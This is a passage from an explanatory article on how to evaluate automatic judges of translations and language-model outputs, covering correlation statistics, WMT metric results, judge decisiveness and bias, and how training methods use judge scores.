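| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The metric chrF is like BLEU but counts shared character sequences. YiSi-1 compares the meaning of a translation with that of a human reference, and YiSi-2 compares it with the source text. On English–German, YiSi-2's correlation of 0.92 with human scores came entirely from giving low scores to very bad systems. Among the other twenty systems, its scores did not correlate with the human scores. The very bad systems also made BLEU look almost as good as YiSi-1.

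Outliers can lower a correlation too. Most metrics overrated one very poor Gujarati–English system, and removing it raises BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. But removing it would also hide the metrics' error, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

They also re-examined a result from the 2019 task. In seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation between metric scores and human scores fell as the organisers narrowed the comparison to the best systems, and it was near zero or negative when only the top four remained. This seemed to show that metrics fail on good translations, where researchers most need them.

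Mathur and colleagues measured how well metrics correlated with human judgments within groups of four or eight neighboring systems in the ranking, moving from worst to best, and found no consistent trend. With groups of four, the correlation was too unstable to interpret. On German–English, BLEU and chrF had a correlation of 1 with human judgments for the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 for the top four, even though the two groups differ by only one system.

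A correlation would also fall among the best systems even if the metric were equally accurate at every level. Suppose a metric's system score is a straight-line function of the human score plus an error of constant size. The squared correlation is then the share of the variance in metric scores that comes from real differences between systems. A correlation of 0.95 over all systems falls to 0.84 among systems whose human scores are half as spread out, and to 0.61 among those a quarter as spread out. The errors stay the same size but matter more when the systems are close, so the lower correlation doesn't show that the metric has become worse at judging good translations.

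### Counting pairs

Tom Kocmi and co-authors proposed pairwise accuracy in 2021, and WMT used it at the system level from 2021 to 2023. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of system pairs that the metric and people rank in the same order, leaving out pairs that people tied. It limits the influence of outliers by ignoring the size of score differences. Without ties, Kendall's tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 90% is a tau of 0.80.

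In the English–German data, the two outliers are in 41 of the 231 pairs. A metric that ordered those 41 correctly and the other 190 at random would get 59% of all pairs right on average, which looks much less impressive than YiSi-2's correlation of 0.92.

But pairwise accuracy is open to the same complaint as Spearman. Misordering two systems that people can barely distinguish counts as much as misordering the best and the worst. Excluding pairs that people scored equally doesn't help much, because averages over hundreds of translations are almost never exactly equal.

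### Comparing degrees of certainty

Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares how strongly the human scores and the metric scores support the same order. For each pair of systems, it uses a p-value: the probability of a lead at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were really interchangeable. The formula is

SPA = average over all pairs of (1 − |*p*(people) − *p*(metric)|)

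Both p-values come from testing the same claim, for example that system A is better than system B. A value near 0 is strong evidence for A, a value near 1 is strong evidence for B, and 0.5 favours neither.

Suppose a test compares systems A and B on four segments, far fewer than a real test would use. A's human scores minus B's are 3, 1, 2 and −1, for a total lead of 5 points. If the systems were interchangeable, each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. Three of the 16 possible sign combinations give A a lead of at least 5, so the human p-value is 3/16, or 0.19. The metric's differences are 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, for a total lead of 0.1. Eight of the 16 combinations give A at least that lead, so the metric's p-value is 0.50.

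The human scores and the metric both rank A first, so pairwise accuracy counts the pair as fully correct. SPA gives it 1 − |0.19 − 0.50|, or 0.69, because the metric's scores provide much weaker evidence for that ranking than the human scores do. SPA can also give a pair more credit than pairwise accuracy does. If the human p-value is 0.45 and the metric's is 0.55, the two rankings are opposite, but there is little evidence for either. Pairwise accuracy gives this pair 0, while SPA gives it 0.90.

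In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) calculated both SPA and pairwise accuracy for the 2025 entries. The two statistics gave similar values and ranked the metrics similarly, but SPA separated the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups and pairwise accuracy into only ten.

SPA takes some account of the gaps between systems, but it doesn't test whether a metric and people agree on the size of those gaps. Multiplying all of a metric's scores by ten, or adding a constant to them, leaves its p-values unchanged. A metric that halved every gap could still have a perfect SPA. The p-values also depend on the number of segments. With enough segments, almost every p-value approaches 0 or 1, and SPA approaches pairwise accuracy.

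Even a metric whose p-value was 0.5 for every pair would have an SPA of at least 0.5, and more if people were often unsure as well, so an SPA of 0.79 is less impressive than it sounds.

### Why rank evidence is often thin

None of these statistics is very informative when there are few systems to rank. WMT typically had ten to fifteen systems per language pair in 2019 and about twenty in 2025, and studies of chatbots often have fewer. Nine systems make 36 pairs. If a judge reverses one pair, tau falls from 1 to (35 − 1)/36, or 0.94, and each further reversal lowers it by another 0.056. A judge with a tau of 0.83 has therefore reversed only one more pair than a judge with a tau of 0.89.

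| Systems | Pairs | Fall in tau when one pair flips |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.333 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.011 |

The human ranking is itself uncertain. Wei and Jia estimated that repeating a human evaluation would reverse 6.5% of system pairs. At that rate, two evaluations of nine systems would differ on two or three of the 36 pairs, and their tau would be about 0.87. A judge with a tau of 0.94 against one human ranking may therefore be no closer to the true order than a judge with a tau of 0.83.

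A wide range of quality makes the problem worse because it fills the test with easy pairs. Suppose the nine systems fall into three groups of three, so far apart in quality that any judge can order the groups. Then 27 of the 36 pairs are between groups and nine are within them. A judge that orders the systems within each group at random will have an average tau of 0.75. It will reach at least 0.83 in 28% of tests and at least 0.89 in 12%, although it can't help anyone choose between two similar systems.

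The choice of systems also affects which metric scores best. MQM penalises errors of meaning (adequacy) as well as unnatural or ungrammatical writing (fluency). Shayegh and colleagues separated the two in five sets of WMT data from 2023 and 2024, and found that adequacy and fluency scores ordered 26 to 33% of system pairs differently. The overall human ranking mostly followed adequacy. A perfect measure of adequacy alone would have had an average pairwise accuracy of 96%, compared with 76% for a perfect measure of fluency alone.

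This is partly because of how MQM weights errors and partly because the systems in the test differed more in adequacy than in fluency. When the team replaced them with synthetic systems built to vary in fluency, the adequacy measure fell to 62% and the fluency measure rose to 82%. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, object that these synthetic systems are unrepresentative, and reweight the real ones instead. They also argue that nobody knows the right mix, because WMT's systems are a small, filtered sample that changes from year to year and between language pairs.

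Automatic scores helped decide which systems people evaluated in 2025. If the metrics badly underrated a system, people might never have scored it, and the error would not have counted against the metrics. The automatic ranking may also have favoured systems that use quality metrics to pick among candidate translations, as Kocmi and colleagues warned when they published it.

### Ties between single translations

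At the segment level there are many more pairs, but also many more ties in the human scores. Under MQM, for example, any two flawless translations score 0. Most metrics give scores with several decimal places and almost never tie, so they get nearly all of these pairs wrong if a tie is the only correct answer. Leaving out the tied pairs avoids this, but then a metric isn't penalized for giving very different scores to equally good translations.

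In 2023 Daniel Deutsch, George Foster and Markus Freitag proposed a version of pairwise accuracy that counts a metric's tie as correct when people also scored the two translations equally. To make this fair to metrics with fine-grained scores, they added tie calibration, which treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. The threshold is whichever value gives that metric its highest accuracy. If people score three translations 0, 0 and −5 and a metric scores them 0.91, 0.88 and 0.60, the metric gets two of the three pairs right without a threshold and all three with a threshold of 0.05. In recent WMT tasks, the comparison covers only translations of the same source segment, so a metric gets no credit for giving lower scores to texts that are harder to translate.

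WMT used this statistic in 2024 and 2025, along with "sentinel" metrics that deliberately lack information and should therefore do badly. One 2024 sentinel used only the source text and another used only the human reference, so each gave every translation of a segment the same score. They were correct exactly when people rated two translations equally, which happened 42.9% of the time on English–German. Even with its best threshold, BLEU scored 43.1%, hardly better than calling every pair a tie.

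### Bringing the gaps back

Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, argue that tie-calibrated accuracy, which Deutsch helped invent, is also a poor test, mainly because it ignores how much translations differ in quality. It penalizes a metric as much for misordering two translations that differ by one minor error as for ranking gibberish above a good translation.

Their alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), takes every pair of translations of the same segment and calculates the human difference *h* and the metric difference *m*. It then pools the pairs from all segments and correlates the two sets of differences. Each pair enters in both directions, as A minus B and as B minus A, so the differences average zero and Pearson's formula simplifies to

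PDP = Σ*hm* / √(Σ*h*² × Σ*m*²)

Suppose there are three pairs of translations. In two of them, the better translation has one fewer minor error, so the human scores differ by 1 point. In the third, the worse output is not a translation at all and loses 25 points.

| | Small pair | Small pair | Large pair | Pairwise accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1 | 25 | | |
| Metric P | −1 | −1 | 20 | 33% | 0.99 |
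| Metric Q | 1 | 1 | −1 | 67% | −0.53 |

Metric Q has higher accuracy because it gets the two trivial pairs right, but a user would clearly be better off with metric P, which has a far higher PDP.

Ordinary Pearson correlations can't do this job as well. If they are calculated separately for each segment, each correlation rests on only a dozen or two translations, and a single minor error among otherwise perfect translations becomes an extreme outlier. If one correlation is calculated over all scores at once, a metric can raise its result by predicting which source texts are harder to translate. In 2024, the correlation over all scores ranked the source-only sentinel 13th of 26 metrics on English–German, although the sentinel gives every translation of a sentence the same score.

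Dilanni and Deutsch support their case with three kinds of evidence. The first comes from another sentinel, whose only input is the translation, so it can detect clumsy writing but not whether the meaning is right. It ranked sixth of the 26 metrics under tie-calibrated accuracy, above the well-established COMET-22, but 16th under PDP.

They also treated two further rounds of human annotation as if they were metrics. People should presumably agree with each other more than metrics agree with them, and on the 2023 English–German data PDP ranked the two rounds first and second, while tie-calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. This is probably the best argument for PDP, since it doesn't depend on a view about which errors matter.

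Finally, they built an artificial metric for each type of error, which detected that type perfectly and ignored all others. Under tie-calibrated accuracy, a metric's score correlated more strongly with how common its type of error was (a rank correlation of 0.66) than with how heavily experts penalised it (0.30). Under PDP, the correlation was stronger with the penalty (0.74) than with frequency (0.40). Someone who wants to avoid serious mistranslations would therefore prefer PDP, but an editor who has to correct every slip may care about the number of errors.

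PDP is sensitive to outliers, as in the example above, where the third pair determines almost the whole result. When Dilanni and Deutsch changed a single score to an extreme value, PDP degraded more than tie-calibrated accuracy. They consider this acceptable because people can inspect the data for outliers and clip them.

When they also added a constant to every score of one system, PDP changed less than tie-calibrated accuracy did. They count this as a strength, because the system-level test should catch such a bias. But a metric can therefore have a high PDP and still favour one system over the others, which is the error that von Däniken and colleagues designed SysDep to measure. Like SPA, PDP is unaffected by a change in the metric's units or a constant added to all its scores. It tests the proportions of the gaps between scores rather than their size, so it is little help in judging how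 large a difference in metric scores people would notice.

### The 2025 results

The 2025 task compared 48 metrics, including 12 general-purpose language models that the organisers prompted to score translations without examples or extra training. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had human references.

| Metric | Systems (SPA) | Segments (tie-calibrated accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
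| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI's o3, with the reference) | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

Large language models were the best judges of systems, but older metrics that compare a translation with a reference did better on segments. GPT-4.1 scored slightly below the sentinel metric that sees only the translation on segments. References helped language models too. Adding a reference raised TASER's segment score from 0.499 to 0.549, but its system score only from 0.833 to 0.846.

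Lavie and colleagues were surprised that chrF and YiSi-1 performed so well, because trained metrics had beaten both in recent years. They suggest several possible reasons: the organisers had chosen harder source texts, the segments were longer and therefore fewer, and the languages and translation quality varied more. Replacing SPA with pairwise accuracy at the system level did not explain the result.

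The handling of ties may explain part of the language models' poor segment scores. A model asked for a score out of 100 tends to give round numbers, so it ties many translations. Calibration can add ties to a metric's scores but can't break the ones already there. A model's many ties would have mattered little on the 2024 English–German data, where people tied 43% of pairs. GEMBA-ESA, a metric based on a prompted language model, easily beat chrF on that data. In 2025 most annotators used a slider and tied far fewer translations. The source-only sentinel's accuracy of 0.193 implies that they tied about a fifth of pairs.

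The two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai, fit this explanation. The same sentinel scored 0.333 there, so people tied about a third of the translations they compared. All twelve language models had higher segment accuracy on these two language pairs than on the other 14, eleven of them by at least 0.045. Claude 4 rose from 0.352 to 0.419, while COMETKiwi, a trained metric that never uses a reference, barely changed. The languages also differ, so this evidence is only suggestive, but 0.352 probably understates how well Claude 4 judges segments. Ties on single segments would also do little harm at the system level, because averages of many round-number scores are rarely equal.

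### The 2026 results

WMT changed both the human evaluation and the segment statistic in 2026. Annotators saw three translations of a text at once, marked the errors in each and scored each translation from 0 to 100. The references, where they existed, were machine translations that people had corrected or an automatic procedure had selected, according to WMT (2026). The title of WMT's findings paper, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, calls compact open models "competitive quality evaluators".

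*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces some of the official results for the eight language pairs the organisers had prioritised. The segment-level statistic was a version of PDP.

| Metric | Segments (PDP) | Systems (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
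| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| GEMBA-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |

The strongest language models now led on segments as well as systems. The statistic, the annotation method, the references and most of the language pairs had also changed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to better models. PDP doesn't require a metric to tie exactly when people do, so round scores should lower a language model's result less than they did in 2025.

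However, one judge based on a language model, GEMBA-poly, was behind chrF on both measures, although Tencent's team writes that all such judges clearly beat conventional metrics such as chrF. At the system level, chrF was only 0.034 behind the leader. chrF, which counts shared character sequences, is still fairly good at ranking translation systems but much poorer at judging a single translation.

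The team also tested its own judge, TransRubric, which prompts a language model to list a translation's errors against a rubric. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, TransRubric scored 0.744 on segments and 0.920 on systems. The official entry that used the same model scored slightly lower on segments and slightly higher on systems. These differences are too small to show that the rubric helps.

A separate comparison in *Hy-MT3* mainly shows how noisy human scores are. Ten annotators who had majored in English scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. Translation experts then revised the scores and averaged them to form a consensus. On pairs of translations of the same text, the annotators agreed with the consensus only 54.7% of the time on average, while TransRubric agreed 59.9% of the time, even though the consensus came from the annotators' own scores. The team also calls TransRubric far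 more consistent than people, because its scores for a translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, compared with 15.6 across the ten annotators. But variation between runs of one judge is not comparable to disagreement between different people, so the comparison shows only that TransRubric gives similar scores each time it is run.

In 2026 WMT also added the task of deciding whether a translation is free of errors and can go out without human review. Teams that entered ordinary quality scores had to set in advance the score above which a translation counts as error-free. WMT evaluates the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's correlation applied to two sets of yes-or-no labels. None of the earlier statistics could have evaluated this task, because adding 20 points to every score would leave a metric's SPA, tie-calibrated accuracy and PDP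 unchanged, even though the metric would then pass translations that contain errors under a threshold fixed beforehand.

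## Can the size of the gap between two systems be trusted?

Some decisions and claims depend on how much better one system is than another. A company that would have to pay more for the better system wants to know whether the improvement is worth the price. Researchers may claim that their method brings twice the gain of an older one, or that progress in their field is slowing down. A judge that ranks every system correctly can still get the size of the differences between their scores wrong.

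The claims require different things of a judge. A claim that one improvement was twice another holds if the judge shrinks or stretches every gap by the same factor, as the judge in the four-system example did by halving them. To decide whether a gain is worth its cost, a buyer also has to know the factor. A buyer who would pay extra for D only if it beat C by at least eight points would wrongly turn it down, because D's ten-point lead looks like five. A claim about a trend requires the factor to stay the same as systems improve. If the judge compresses gaps near the top of its scale, steady progress will look like a slowdown.

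### How gaps shrink and widen

Random error shrinks gaps, as it did for the pass/fail judge with constant error rates, and so does a ceiling on the scale. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a language model judged classroom activities that several AI systems had designed. The largest difference it found was under 7% of the scale, and on several criteria it gave every system close to full marks. The rubric may have contributed to this as much as the judge did, because expert teachers' numerical ratings were also inconclusive.

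Leniency distorts a gap only if the judge is more lenient toward one system than the other. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared a judge with three human raters on work that participants had produced with GPT or Claude models. The judge scored the GPT work 0.33 points higher than the raters did and the Claude work 0.15 points higher. This difference shifts the gap by 0.18 points in GPT's favour. The p-value for this shift is 0.07, so the result neither establishes a bias nor rules one out.

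Judges can also widen gaps, as Stephan and colleagues' judges did by favouring the stronger model's answers. But an accurate gap can look too wide if noise in the human votes has shrunk the human gap. Suppose system X gives the better answer to 95% of prompts, but voters pick the worse answer one time in six. X then wins 0.95 × 5/6 + 0.05 × 1/6 of the votes, or 80%. A judge that reports 95% would be right, although it would seem to exaggerate.

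If the voters disagreed only because their tastes differed, 80% would be the correct share of votes to predict. A judge with one fixed taste could then report too wide a gap, even if that taste matched the majority's.

### Decisive judges

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) measured this widening in *JuStRank*, a benchmark that tests how well judges rank whole systems. They collected 63 systems' responses to 500 difficult prompts and scored them with 48 judge set-ups. Eight of these were reward models, which are trained to give each response a single score. The other 40 came from using ten language models with four kinds of judging prompt. Depending on the prompt, the model gave a score from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", a yes or no (scored by the probability of "yes"), or a preference between the response and one from an older GPT-4 model.

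The human reference was Chatbot Arena's ranking for difficult English prompts. The best set-up, Qwen2.5-72B with the five labels, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, which means it ordered about one in twelve pairs of systems incorrectly. This probably overstates its accuracy slightly, because the team chose the best judging prompt and averaging method for each model after seeing the results. The kind of judging prompt mattered nearly as much as the model.

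Judges that did better on RewardBench, a benchmark of choices between individual responses, were not always better at ranking systems. Some reward models with 8 billion parameters ranked systems about as well as much larger language models. Part of the mismatch may arise because the prompts differed slightly from RewardBench's and because developers may have tuned their reward models to do well on that benchmark.

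To check the size of the gaps, Gera and colleagues compared each judge's win rate (the share of prompts on which one system scored higher, leaving out ties) with the win rate among Arena voters for 968 pairs of systems. Some judges consistently gave more lopsided results than the voters did. When voters preferred one system about 80% of the time, its win rate with Llama 3.1 405B as judge tended to be above 90%.

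The team calls this decisiveness and measures it by fitting an S-shaped curve, the cumulative beta distribution with both parameters equal to α. If α is 1, the judge and the voters report the same win rates. Higher values mean a more decisive judge, and values below 1 an indecisive one. For α = 3, a voters' win rate of *x* becomes 10*x*³ − 15*x*⁴ + 6*x*⁵:

| Voters' win rate | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
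|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's win rate, α = 3 | 50% | 68% | 84% | 94% | 99% |

This judge always picks the same winner as the voters, but it doesn't scale all gaps by the same factor. It reports a rise from 50% to 60% as 18 points and a rise from 80% to 90% as 5, so the ratios between gains are wrong too. If a developer's model gained ten points a year against a fixed opponent, its progress would appear to slow.

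Gera and colleagues suggest two causes. Voters may differ in their preferences, and judges may use shortcuts to recognise strong systems. The judges differed widely even though all were compared with the same human votes, which supports the second cause, but the team could not settle the question.

Leaving out ties may also contribute. Suppose X is clearly better on 40 prompts and Y on 5, while the other 55 are close, with X slightly ahead on 30 and Y on 25. A judge with a fine scale gives X a win rate of 70%. A judge with only five labels may call all 55 close prompts ties, and leaving those out gives X 40 wins out of 45, or 89%. This would fit the finding that language models were most decisive when they used the five labels, which produced many ties, and were not decisive when the score was the probability of "yes", which should rarely tie.

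A judge's decisiveness, whatever its cause, helps to pick a winner. If one system wins 60% of comparisons, it will come out ahead about 85% of the time on 25 randomly chosen prompts. If the judge raises that win rate to 68%, the better system will come out ahead about 97% of the time. The higher win rate exaggerates the margin, but it also means that the judge needs fewer responses to find the winner.

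A decisive judge can also favour the wrong system. Gera and colleagues define a judge's bias toward a system as its win rate according to the judge minus its win rate among voters, averaged over its opponents. Decisiveness alone would make this positive for strong systems and negative for weak ones, so they first adjust the voters' win rates with the judge's fitted curve. The standard deviation of a judge's biases across all systems measures how unevenly the judge treats them. Most judges strongly favoured Athene-70B and often ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 ranked 27th among voters, but its median rank among judges was 38th.

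More decisive judges ranked systems better (a correlation of 0.55 with tau), and more biased judges ranked them worse (−0.56). Decisiveness and bias were almost unrelated to each other (−0.07), and together they account for a little under 60% of the variance in tau. But making a judge more decisive would not necessarily improve its ranking. Random errors both pull win rates toward 50% and damage the ranking, which could produce the correlation between decisiveness and tau even if decisiveness itself had no effect. The 48 set-ups include only ten language models, so they provide less evidence than 48 separate judges would.

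### A gap 2.8 times as large

In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) found a similar exaggeration on an ordinary five-point scale. A decompiler turns a finished program back into readable code, but the code is full of meaningless names such as "iVar1". Asjad had Claude Sonnet 5 rewrite this code and Claude Haiku 4.5 rate both versions. A human volunteer who did not know the hypotheses rated 20 of the same pairs.

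| Average usefulness, out of 5 | Raw code | Rewritten code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The judge and the volunteer both scored the rewritten code higher than the raw code, and their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.77. But the gap between the raw and rewritten code was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the volunteer's. Most of this difference came from the raw code, which the judge scored 1.7 points lower than the volunteer did, while it scored the rewritten code half a point higher than the volunteer did.

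The correlation may overstate how well the judge ranks code. Half of the 40 ratings were for raw code and half for rewritten code, so a judge that could only tell the two kinds apart would still have a fairly high correlation. A single correction factor would not fix the gaps either, because the judge's gap was about 2.3 times the volunteer's for clear structure, 1.4 times for clear names and 1.1 times for useful comments.

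One volunteer's ratings are weak evidence about people in general. The volunteer had no experience of reverse engineering, and on four repeated pairs gave the same rating only a quarter of the time. That inconsistency should mostly average out, however, and the judge's gap was larger than the volunteer's in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the difference between the two raters is probably real. We can't tell which is closer to what an expert would say. Asjad recommends checking judges on the size of effects as well as on ranking.

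### When a large gap makes the winner safer

A judge's choice of winner can be more reliable when the gap is large, even if the judge gets the gap's size wrong. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026) tested this in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, which compares systems that store scientific papers and retrieve passages for a language model to answer from. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers out of ten. People then compared 112 random pairs of answers without seeing the scores or knowing which system each answer came from. They called 51 pairs a tie and chose a winner in the other 61.

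| Gap between Gemini's two scores | Gemini and the human chose the same winner |
|---|---|
| 0–2 points | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| 2–4 points | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| 4 points or more | 29 of 29 (100%) |

Earlier work found the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between two models' win rates grew. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a language model judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Its choices correlated with human preferences at 0.49 overall and at 0.66 on pairs it placed far apart.

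Agreement between the judge and people, counting ties, peaked at 77% when Sheverev and colleagues treated any gap of up to one point as a tie. They conclude from this that the judge can resolve differences of about one point. But the one-point threshold depends on how often these particular people called ties. The results for gaps of 0 to 2 points are also pooled, so they don't show whether a gap of 1.5 points predicts human preference better than chance.

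They also advise against claiming that one system outranks another when their scores differ by less than one or two points. This applies a result about single answers to averages over many questions, where random errors largely cancel. In their own data, a simple retrieval system beat one called Hindsight by 0.72 points over 66 questions, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 1.30. That lead is below their threshold, but it is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions they asked. However, if the judge consistently scored one system's answers two points too high relative to the other's, even a gap above the threshold could be misleading.

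### Converting metric differences into human agreement

Machine translation researchers have tried to work out how large a metric difference must be before people are likely to agree with it. In 2020, Mathur and colleagues proposed setting a minimum improvement by counting two kinds of mistake: accepting gains that are not significant in human ratings, and rejecting gains that are. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) provides a conversion table for ten metrics.

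They used a private collection of human evaluations covering 6,530 pairs of translation systems and 94 languages. For each difference in metric score, they took the 300 pairs with the closest differences and calculated how often the metric and people preferred the same system. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results. The table gives the score difference needed for several levels of agreement, with COMET-type scores multiplied by 100.

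| Metric | 70% agreement | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.39 | 2.34 | never | never |
| chrF | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 | never |
| COMET-22 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| CometKiwi-22 (no reference) | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 | 2.74 |

The table puts differences on unlike metrics on a common scale. A gain of 2.34 BLEU points is about as trustworthy as a gain of 0.56 on COMET-22. A metric that uses little of its scale isn't necessarily a poor one, because a gap's reliability depends on its size relative to the metric's errors, not the length of the scale. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) warns that nine systems' averages covered only about 3 to 8% of the range of learned metrics, so small fluctuations could reverse their order. But CometKiwi-22 reaches 90% agreement with a difference of less than 1% of its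 scale.

The percentages measure confidence in which system is better, not how much better it is. If a difference corresponds to 80% agreement, people would probably prefer the same system, but they might find it slightly better or much better. So the table can't support a claim of "twice the improvement". Pairwise Difference Pearson, the statistic that Dilanni and Deutsch proposed, comes closer to testing such claims, but only for single translations.

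Agreement also differs from statistical significance. With a large enough test, a team can report a significant gain that people would not notice. Kocmi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the estimated agreement alongside the metric difference and the significance test.

### Does the conversion carry over?

Kocmi and colleagues checked their table on 1,414 pairs of systems from the 2022 and 2023 WMT contests. Actual agreement generally rose with estimated agreement, but the table underestimated agreement for COMET-22 and greatly overestimated it for an older metric, COMET-QE-21.

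The relationship between the two systems made a much bigger difference. When one system was an improved version of the other, a lead of 2 BLEU points matched the human preference about 90% of the time. When different teams had built the systems, it matched only about 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. Two versions of one system probably share many traits that raise or lower their BLEU scores, so the resulting errors cancel in the difference. The relationship between the systems affected CometKiwi-22 much less. Kocmi and colleagues advise against using BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems at all, as many leaderboards do.

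Newer systems may also need a new table. CometKiwi-22 agreed with people on 84.3% of the pairs from 2019 to 2021 but only 74.5% of those from 2022 and 2023. The drop doesn't prove that the conversion changed. Newer systems may have been closer together, and the table predicts lower agreement for smaller gaps. The human evaluation and the kinds of text also changed. Almost none of the systems used large language models, so the table is weak evidence about today's translation systems.

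The conversion can fail badly outside its original setting. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 keen readers compare published human translations of novels with translations by AI agents. CometKiwi scored the AI versions 3.8 points higher on a 100-point scale, more than three times the difference that corresponds to 95% agreement in Kocmi's table. Yet readers chose the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages. After reading excerpts of about 8,000 words, they preferred it in 19 of 30 cases, which is too few to be conclusive.

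This is a harsh test, because the table was meant for comparing machine translation systems with each other, and because the readers judged the English text as fiction while CometKiwi compares it with the source. But a publisher deciding whether to replace a translator would want to know what readers think, and the version that scored much higher on the metric was the one readers liked less.

Metrics can also track human ratings poorly on informal writing. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) found that scores for single translations correlated with human ratings at only 0.21 for CometKiwi and 0.06 for XCOMET, on 1,444 translations of social media posts between Chinese and English. System averages could be useful despite this, but the low correlations are a reason not to assume that the old thresholds still apply.

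In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a language-model judge preferred translations made with instructions about their audience and purpose, while XCOMET-XL scored them 1.4 to 4.9 points lower. By the thresholds for the larger XXL version, a drop of that size would correspond to over 80% agreement that the instructions had made the translations worse. The judge and the metric disagreed most often on conversations and social media, where the metric seemed to penalise translations for being suitably informal.

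Kocmi and colleagues found similar results for translation into and out of English, but did not have enough data to check each language pair. Chinese, Japanese and Korean also fitted the general pattern for CometKiwi-22, but not for chrF. When Kocmi and colleagues later compared metrics for the 2025 WMT ranking, the metrics agreed least with each other on Bhojpuri, Maasai and Marathi. The correlation between CometKiwi and a GPT-4.1 judge was 0.09 on English–Bhojpuri, compared with 0.75 on English–Bengali. Two metrics that hardly agree can't both reliably predict the same human preferences, so using a threshold from better-studied languages would be risky for pairs like English–Bhojpuri.

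Language can shift a general-purpose judge's scores as well. In *MuRating* (2025), GPT-4o rated the same content in different languages, and each score was an average of 20 ratings. Scores between 3 and 6 varied considerably between languages, while very low and very high scores were more stable. GPT-4o's results were much more consistent when it compared two texts instead of scoring each separately.

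Kocmi and colleagues left open whether a gain of one BLEU point means the same at a score of 20 as at 60. Deviyani and Diaz (2025) provide some evidence in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*. They damaged translations, for example by dropping a word or swapping two, and measured how often each metric scored the undamaged version higher. This accuracy was low for poor translations and rose almost steadily with quality. Both the accuracy and the ranking of the metrics also varied with the system that had produced the translations.

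This suggests that one conversion won't fit every quality level, though the test may exaggerate the difference. Removing a word from a good translation usually makes it worse, but removing one from an already garbled translation may do no harm. The test would then count the metric as wrong for not lowering its score, even though people might not see any loss of quality.

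## What does training need from the judge's scores?

Developers also use judges to train language models, and the scores influence which answers a model learns to give. A leaderboard compares systems by their average scores, but most training methods compare several answers to the same prompt. Each method also discards some of the information in the scores, and errors in the discarded part don't affect training.

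| Use | What the judge must get right | Changes to its scores that make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of *n* answers | The top answer to each prompt | Any increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt, and any reshuffling below the top |
| Making preference pairs | The better answer in each pair | Any increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt |
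| Reinforcement learning that normalizes scores within each prompt (GRPO) | The relative sizes of the gaps between answers to one prompt | An offset and a positive scale factor, even different ones for each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning that only subtracts an average for each prompt (RLOO) | The gaps between answers to one prompt, in the same units for every prompt | An offset, even a different one for each prompt |
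| Filtering data by a cut-off | Which answers lie above the cut-off, across all prompts | Any change that moves no answer across the cut-off |
| Choosing a checkpoint | The order of the averages of nearly equal models | An offset or positive scale factor shared by all scores |

### Choosing the best answer

In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the judge picks one, so only its top choice matters. Suppose people score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the judge scores them 3, 2, 1 and 4. The judge puts three of the six pairs in the wrong order, so Kendall's tau is 0, but it picks the best answer. A judge that scored them 1, 2, 4 and 3 would have a tau of 0.67 but pick the answer people scored 3 instead of the one they scored 10.

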